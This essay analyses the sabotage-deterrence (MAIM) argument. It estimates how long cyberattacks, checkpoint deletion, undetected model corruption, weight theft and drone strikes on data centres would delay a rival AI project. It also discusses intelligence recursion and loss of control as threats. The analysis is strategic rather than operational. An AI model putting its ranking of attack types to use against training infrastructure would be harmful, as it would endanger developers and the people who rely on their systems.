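In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers would disable a rival's AI project before it could produce AI capable of dominating other countries or escaping human control. A government that expected this would hold back. The argument depends on what they call the "relative ease" of sabotage.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible attacks that starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centres or power plants to a wider conflict. In one covert option, "hackers quietly degrade the training process" so that the finished model is disappointing. They compare this to Stuxnet, the malicious software that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment.

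Covert degradation would probably gain an attacker less time than the comparison suggests, because a loss large enough to cause a long delay would be hard to hide. The paper also says that training runs are unpredictable enough to give many cyberattacks cover. They now provide less cover, since ByteDance can repeat its training steps exactly with almost no slowing down.

Covert sabotage also includes attacks that make GPUs fail more often. At Llama 3's failure rate, a run that saves checkpoints at the best interval and needs ten minutes for each restart loses about 8% of its time. If failures became four times as frequent, it would lose 26%, and a 54-day run would last about two weeks longer. This assumes, though, that engineers tolerate the extra failures for two months without finding the cause.

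Hendrycks and colleagues think a state cannot feasibly protect its project, but most of their evidence is about missiles. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Protecting checkpoints from loss is far cheaper, and a project needs most of the same equipment anyway to handle ordinary breakdowns.

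### Doubts about how much an attack would achieve

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would work reliably enough to deter anyone. They argue that cyberattacks alone might not prevent AI development, and that a country could rebuild destroyed data centres or move the training elsewhere. The attacker would also run a large risk. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Few governments would accept even a small chance of that for a two-week delay.

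David Abecassis makes a similar objection in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. One of his main doubts is whether sabotage can deny a rival progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes, more mildly, that deterrence might slow the development of the most advanced systems for a while but is unlikely to halt progress permanently.

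The only critic to put a number on digital attacks is the forum reader quoted at the start, who estimated "days to weeks", reasoning that the United States has dozens of large data-centre campuses run by several fairly independent companies, and that if AI produced new kinds of attack, it would soon produce defences against them too. The estimate is a judgement, not based on a model. The 15 days in the worked incident fall within the same range but also rest on assumptions, so they only weakly support the estimate.

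### What the defenders reply

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer several critics. They most want to deter an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. Abecassis worries that a recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, it would take months to years, leaving plenty of time to disrupt it.

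Having time to attack doesn't mean the attack will gain much time. If a recursion needs six months and an attack stops it for 15 days, the recursion takes six and a half months. To double its length, the attacker would have to cause the same delay about 12 times.

Repeated attacks also tend to get harder, because the defender repairs the weakness that each one exposes. Suppose the first attack delays training by 15 days and each later one causes 80% as much delay as the one before. Even an endless series would add up to only 75 days. For the total to reach six months, each attack would have to cause at least 92% as much delay as the one before.

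A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, who apparently worked on the original paper, argues that if progress speeds up, even a short delay could create a large gap in capability. The commenter also counts stealing a rival's weights as sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that sabotage can be useful without stopping development. A limited attack shows how strongly a state objects and that it is willing to go further, and the threat makes the rival spend money on protection instead of research. They hope that deterrence can hold off dangerous projects "for some years", until states have better ways to check on each other. A single digital attack would cause a much shorter delay, so their hope depends on the rival stopping voluntarily or on the threat of something worse.

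### Delays compared with leads

The table combines the estimates from earlier sections. Each row except the first includes time to rebuild and check the cluster. The low figures allow four days for this: one for a well-practised rebuild and three for the investigation. The high figures allow 38 days, the time Jaguar Land Rover took to reopen its first factories.

| What the attack does | Low delay | High delay | Assumption that drives the difference | Leads that the high delay would erase |
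|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the run but leaves saved data and management systems intact | 1 hour | 14 days | Whether staff restart at once or investigate first, as OpenAI did | two weeks |
| Wipes the management software but leaves the checkpoints | 4 days | 38 days | How long the staff take to rebuild the cluster and trust it | two weeks |
| Also deletes the newest checkpoints, leaving a copy at another site | 5 days | 45 days | Whether that copy is a day or a week old | two weeks |
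| Corrupts the model without anyone noticing at first | 7 days | 59 days | Whether the newest clean checkpoint is 3 or 21 days old | two weeks |
| Destroys every copy of the unfinished model | 19 days | 128 days | Whether the attack comes halfway through a 29-day run or at the end of a three-month run | two weeks and three months |

Any of the five attacks could erase a two-week lead if recovery went badly, and losing every copy of the weights would erase it even on the low estimate. A three-month lead would survive everything except the loss of every copy late in a long run. A one-year lead would survive all five attacks, with at least 237 days left.

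In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States. No single attack in the table would close that gap. Leads between companies in the same country can be much shorter, but those companies are not threatening each other with sabotage.

The outcomes in these rows are not equally likely. In the earlier example of five copies with a shared weakness, an attacker had only a 5.2% chance of destroying all of them. A 128-day loss requires that rare success and also a long run, an attack at the worst possible moment and a slow recovery. A successful digital attack would more often set training back by days or weeks.

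None of the high estimates reaches Delaney's six-month threshold. Delaney puts the chance that the whole deterrence argument holds and AI slows by at least that much at about 25%. This is the product of a 70% chance that China expects a US superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 60% chance that it then causes such a delay, and a 60% chance that the United States backs down. The estimate for causing a delay covers missile strikes and even nuclear attacks as well as hacking. If the table is roughly right, most of that 60% chance of delay must come from physical attacks or a long campaign.

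### Why a country may lose less than the company

The table overstates the effect on a country's lead because it treats a delay to one training run as a delay to everything. OpenAI's pauses, for example, stopped only part of its work. A country may also have another company that is almost as far ahead. If $D$ is the delay to the run, $s$ the share of the company's progress that depends on it, and $g$ the gap between that company and the next-best one at home, then

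$$\text{national lead lost} = \min(s \times D,\; g)$$

Suppose half of the leading company's progress depends on the run, and a second company is 30 days behind. A 38-day delay to the run then sets the country back 19 days. A 128-day delay would set the leading company back 64 days but the country only 30, because by then the second company would have taken the lead. To set the country back further, an attacker would have to stop both companies, and probably a third.

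These numbers matter for deterrence because a government compares what it would lose in an attack with what it would lose by giving in. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues argue that these losses are about the same, since the country loses its programme either way, so the threat may not deter anyone. The objection is stronger for a digital attack, which would delay the programme but not end it. A government would lose far more by giving up years of progress than by accepting a 38-day delay.

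The threat of a cyberattack could still deter the government if it saw such an attack as a warning of missiles to come, but mainly because it would fear the missiles.

### What erasing the weights leaves behind

A company that loses its newest model usually still has its chips, code, data and older models, and its staff still know how they built the one they lost. It keeps more of its lead if that lead came mainly from knowing better methods than if it came mainly from having already finished a very large training run.

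Recent evidence suggests that methods matter a lot. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new benchmark records. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits rapid algorithmic progress, meaning better ways to design and train models that get more capability from the same amount of computing.

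The 29-day run in the earlier sections used exactly $10^{26}$ operations, so retraining most of these models on the same 100,000 chips would take less than 29 days. A run half as large would take about 15 days.

A second attempt could also use methods discovered since the first one began. If progress cut the computing needed for a given result to a third every year (an assumption, not Kaplan's figure), a company that repeated a run three months after starting it would need about 24% less computing. It might prefer to train a better model instead of recreating the one it lost, and the attack would then have set it back even less.

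Developers can also make a model much more capable without repeating pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for three versions of Claude Sonnet. Their prediction errors after pre-training were nearly identical, but the models scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and its GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 was better than o3 after pre-training. The tests were not all run the same way, so small differences mean little.

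The later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, probably account for much of these gains. A company that lost its newest pre-trained model could therefore apply improved later training to an older one and still make progress. This would help less if the attack also destroyed the results of the later stages.

Algorithmic progress also limits what a thief gains, because stolen weights let a rival match one finished model without giving it the methods behind the next one. Theft still usually narrows a lead more than destruction does. In the five-copy example, a thief has an 84% chance of getting the model, so a rival three months behind would gain an expected 76 days or so on that model. Trying to destroy every copy at the end of the 29-day run would set the owner back by an expected day and a half, not counting recovery time.

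Stealing a rival's model helps a state that fears domination by that rival, but not one that fears the rival will lose control of its AI. The dangerous project continues at full speed, and a second country now has the same model. Only delay addresses the fear of lost control, and digital attacks are least effective at causing delay.

### When progress is very fast

The best reply from defenders of deterrence by sabotage is that each lost day may soon mean much more lost progress than it does now. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a recursion, in which AI carries out AI research, that makes the research ten times as fast. Stopping it for 15 days would then prevent as much progress as 150 days produce at today's pace.

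Suppose the leading country is 90 days ahead when its recursion starts, while its rival continues at the ordinary pace. Measured in days of ordinary progress, the gap after a month would be

$$90 + 300 - 30 = 360 \text{ days}$$

If an attack stopped the recursion for 15 days of that month, the leader would gain 150 days instead of 300, and the gap would be 210 days. That is a large effect for a short interruption. But 15 days later, the leader would have gained the full 300 days, and the gap would be 345 days. The attack would only have delayed the rival's problem by about two weeks.

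Those two weeks could still be decisive if the rival used them to start its own recursion, reach an agreement or prepare another attack. This fits the defenders' view of sabotage as a way to gain time for negotiation. The value of a short delay therefore depends mostly on what the two governments do next, which can't be predicted from failure logs.

It is hard to tell how close AI companies are to such speeds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

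Figures from OpenAI are ambiguous too. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that the prediction error of OpenAI's pre-trained models has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Gains in the models' measured capabilities have not sped up as much, and researchers disagree about why. Multiplying every delay by ten would go well beyond this evidence.

### Attacks on buildings and chips

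Physical attacks destroy chips, which no checkpoint can replace. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six Russian data centres of Yandex, the country's largest internet company. The first strike, overnight on 7 October, started a fire at Sasovo, which reportedly houses two of the three supercomputers Yandex uses to train AI. Later strikes hit Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir that weekend. Two of the three sites shut down completely, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*.

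Yandex announced on 10 November that it had restored about 97% of the cloud customers' data affected by the strikes and that the other 3% was permanently lost, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). Customers who had turned on automated backups lost no data. The company blamed the losses on severe equipment damage and on customers who had kept no external backups.

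The equipment will take longer to replace. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) cites a Kommersant report that deliveries could take up to six months. That is an upper estimate from one unnamed industry source, but it equals Delaney's threshold. Yandex's supercomputers run on Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia can't easily replace because its access to advanced chips is limited, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. An American company could order new chips more freely or rent them.

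The same article describes an earlier case, in March 2026, when Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. In September, Amazon concluded that it could not recover data held only at two of these sites, but most of its customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or other copies. In both cases, the copies kept elsewhere were usable, and the remaining problem was the buildings.

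A quantitative model from 2026 estimates that a much larger campaign, one that destroyed a country's AI chips, would delay that country from reaching superhuman AI by very roughly one to five years. The model forecasts how many chips the United States and China will have and how quickly their AI methods will improve, then removes some of the chips and calculates the resulting delay for each country. It varies the share of chips destroyed, whether the attacker also hits the factories that make them, and whether the attacks continue.

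Destroying even 90% of the existing chips once has surprisingly little effect in the model, because each year's new chips outnumber the previous year's. Attacks on chip production cause a peak delay almost ten times as long as that. They matter less if they come late, when a country already has most of the chips it needs. Attacks in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of three years or less in every scenario. Even the more limited campaigns would involve dozens of targets in a nuclear-armed country.

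The results depend heavily on how the victim responds. In the model, the country keeps building data centres as planned, but the author concedes that private investors might refuse to pay for buildings that could be bombed, which would lengthen the delay. A government could also shorten the delay by giving 90% of the surviving chips to its leading laboratory, which would nearly cancel the effect of a one-off attack on both data centres and factories.

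The model doesn't include cyberattacks. Its author suggests that they might be enough to deter some uses of AI, but says nobody yet knows how effective these milder forms of sabotage would be. The model therefore can't be used to confirm the digital estimates in the table, though it does show how different the two kinds of attack are. The low end of its range, one year, is almost three times the longest digital delay in the table.

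This difference is a problem for defenders of MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop better cyberattacks so that they don't have to use missiles. But if a project can recover from a cyberattack within weeks, a rival that needs a longer delay has to threaten the project's buildings. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI projects may become so secure against hacking that deterrence depends on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Good backups could lead to the same result even if the project's security stayed poor.

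States could try to avoid this by agreeing to leave their AI projects vulnerable, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend agreements not to fortify data centres. It is hard to see how such agreements could cover checkpoints. A cluster that fails every few hours can't train a large model without checkpoints, and an inspector could hardly tell a backup kept in case of hardware faults from one kept in case of sabotage.

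### What could change the estimates

Digital attacks would be more effective if a government merged its leading companies into one project. No second company could take over, so the limit $g$ in the formula above would no longer help. A single project might also keep everything under one set of administrator accounts. Governments may be tempted to concentrate AI development for other reasons. In the 2026 model, for example, the best response to a physical attack is to hand the surviving chips to one laboratory, but this would leave the country more exposed to the next digital attack.

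AI-run research would make each lost day matter more, and it could also lengthen the delay. Today, a company that distrusts its newest model can set it aside while its staff keep working. If AI systems did most of the research, suspected tampering would stop the research too, and $s$ would approach 1. The company would also have to decide whether to trust the code and experiments those systems had already produced.

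Of the improvements still available, faster rebuilding and investigation would reduce the delays most. AI agents could reinstall servers, compare files with signed records and search for other weaknesses, as OpenAI's agents did before training resumed in October. If they cut the time for rebuilding and checking from the high estimate of 38 days to 10, the worst case in the second row of the table would no longer erase a two-week lead.

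Attackers will have AI agents too, and it isn't clear which side will gain more. A defender's agents have full access to the logs, the old checkpoints and the original software, while an intruder's have to work without being noticed. But the defender has to be able to trust its own agents, and after a serious intrusion the safest choice may be to use an older model restored from an offline copy.
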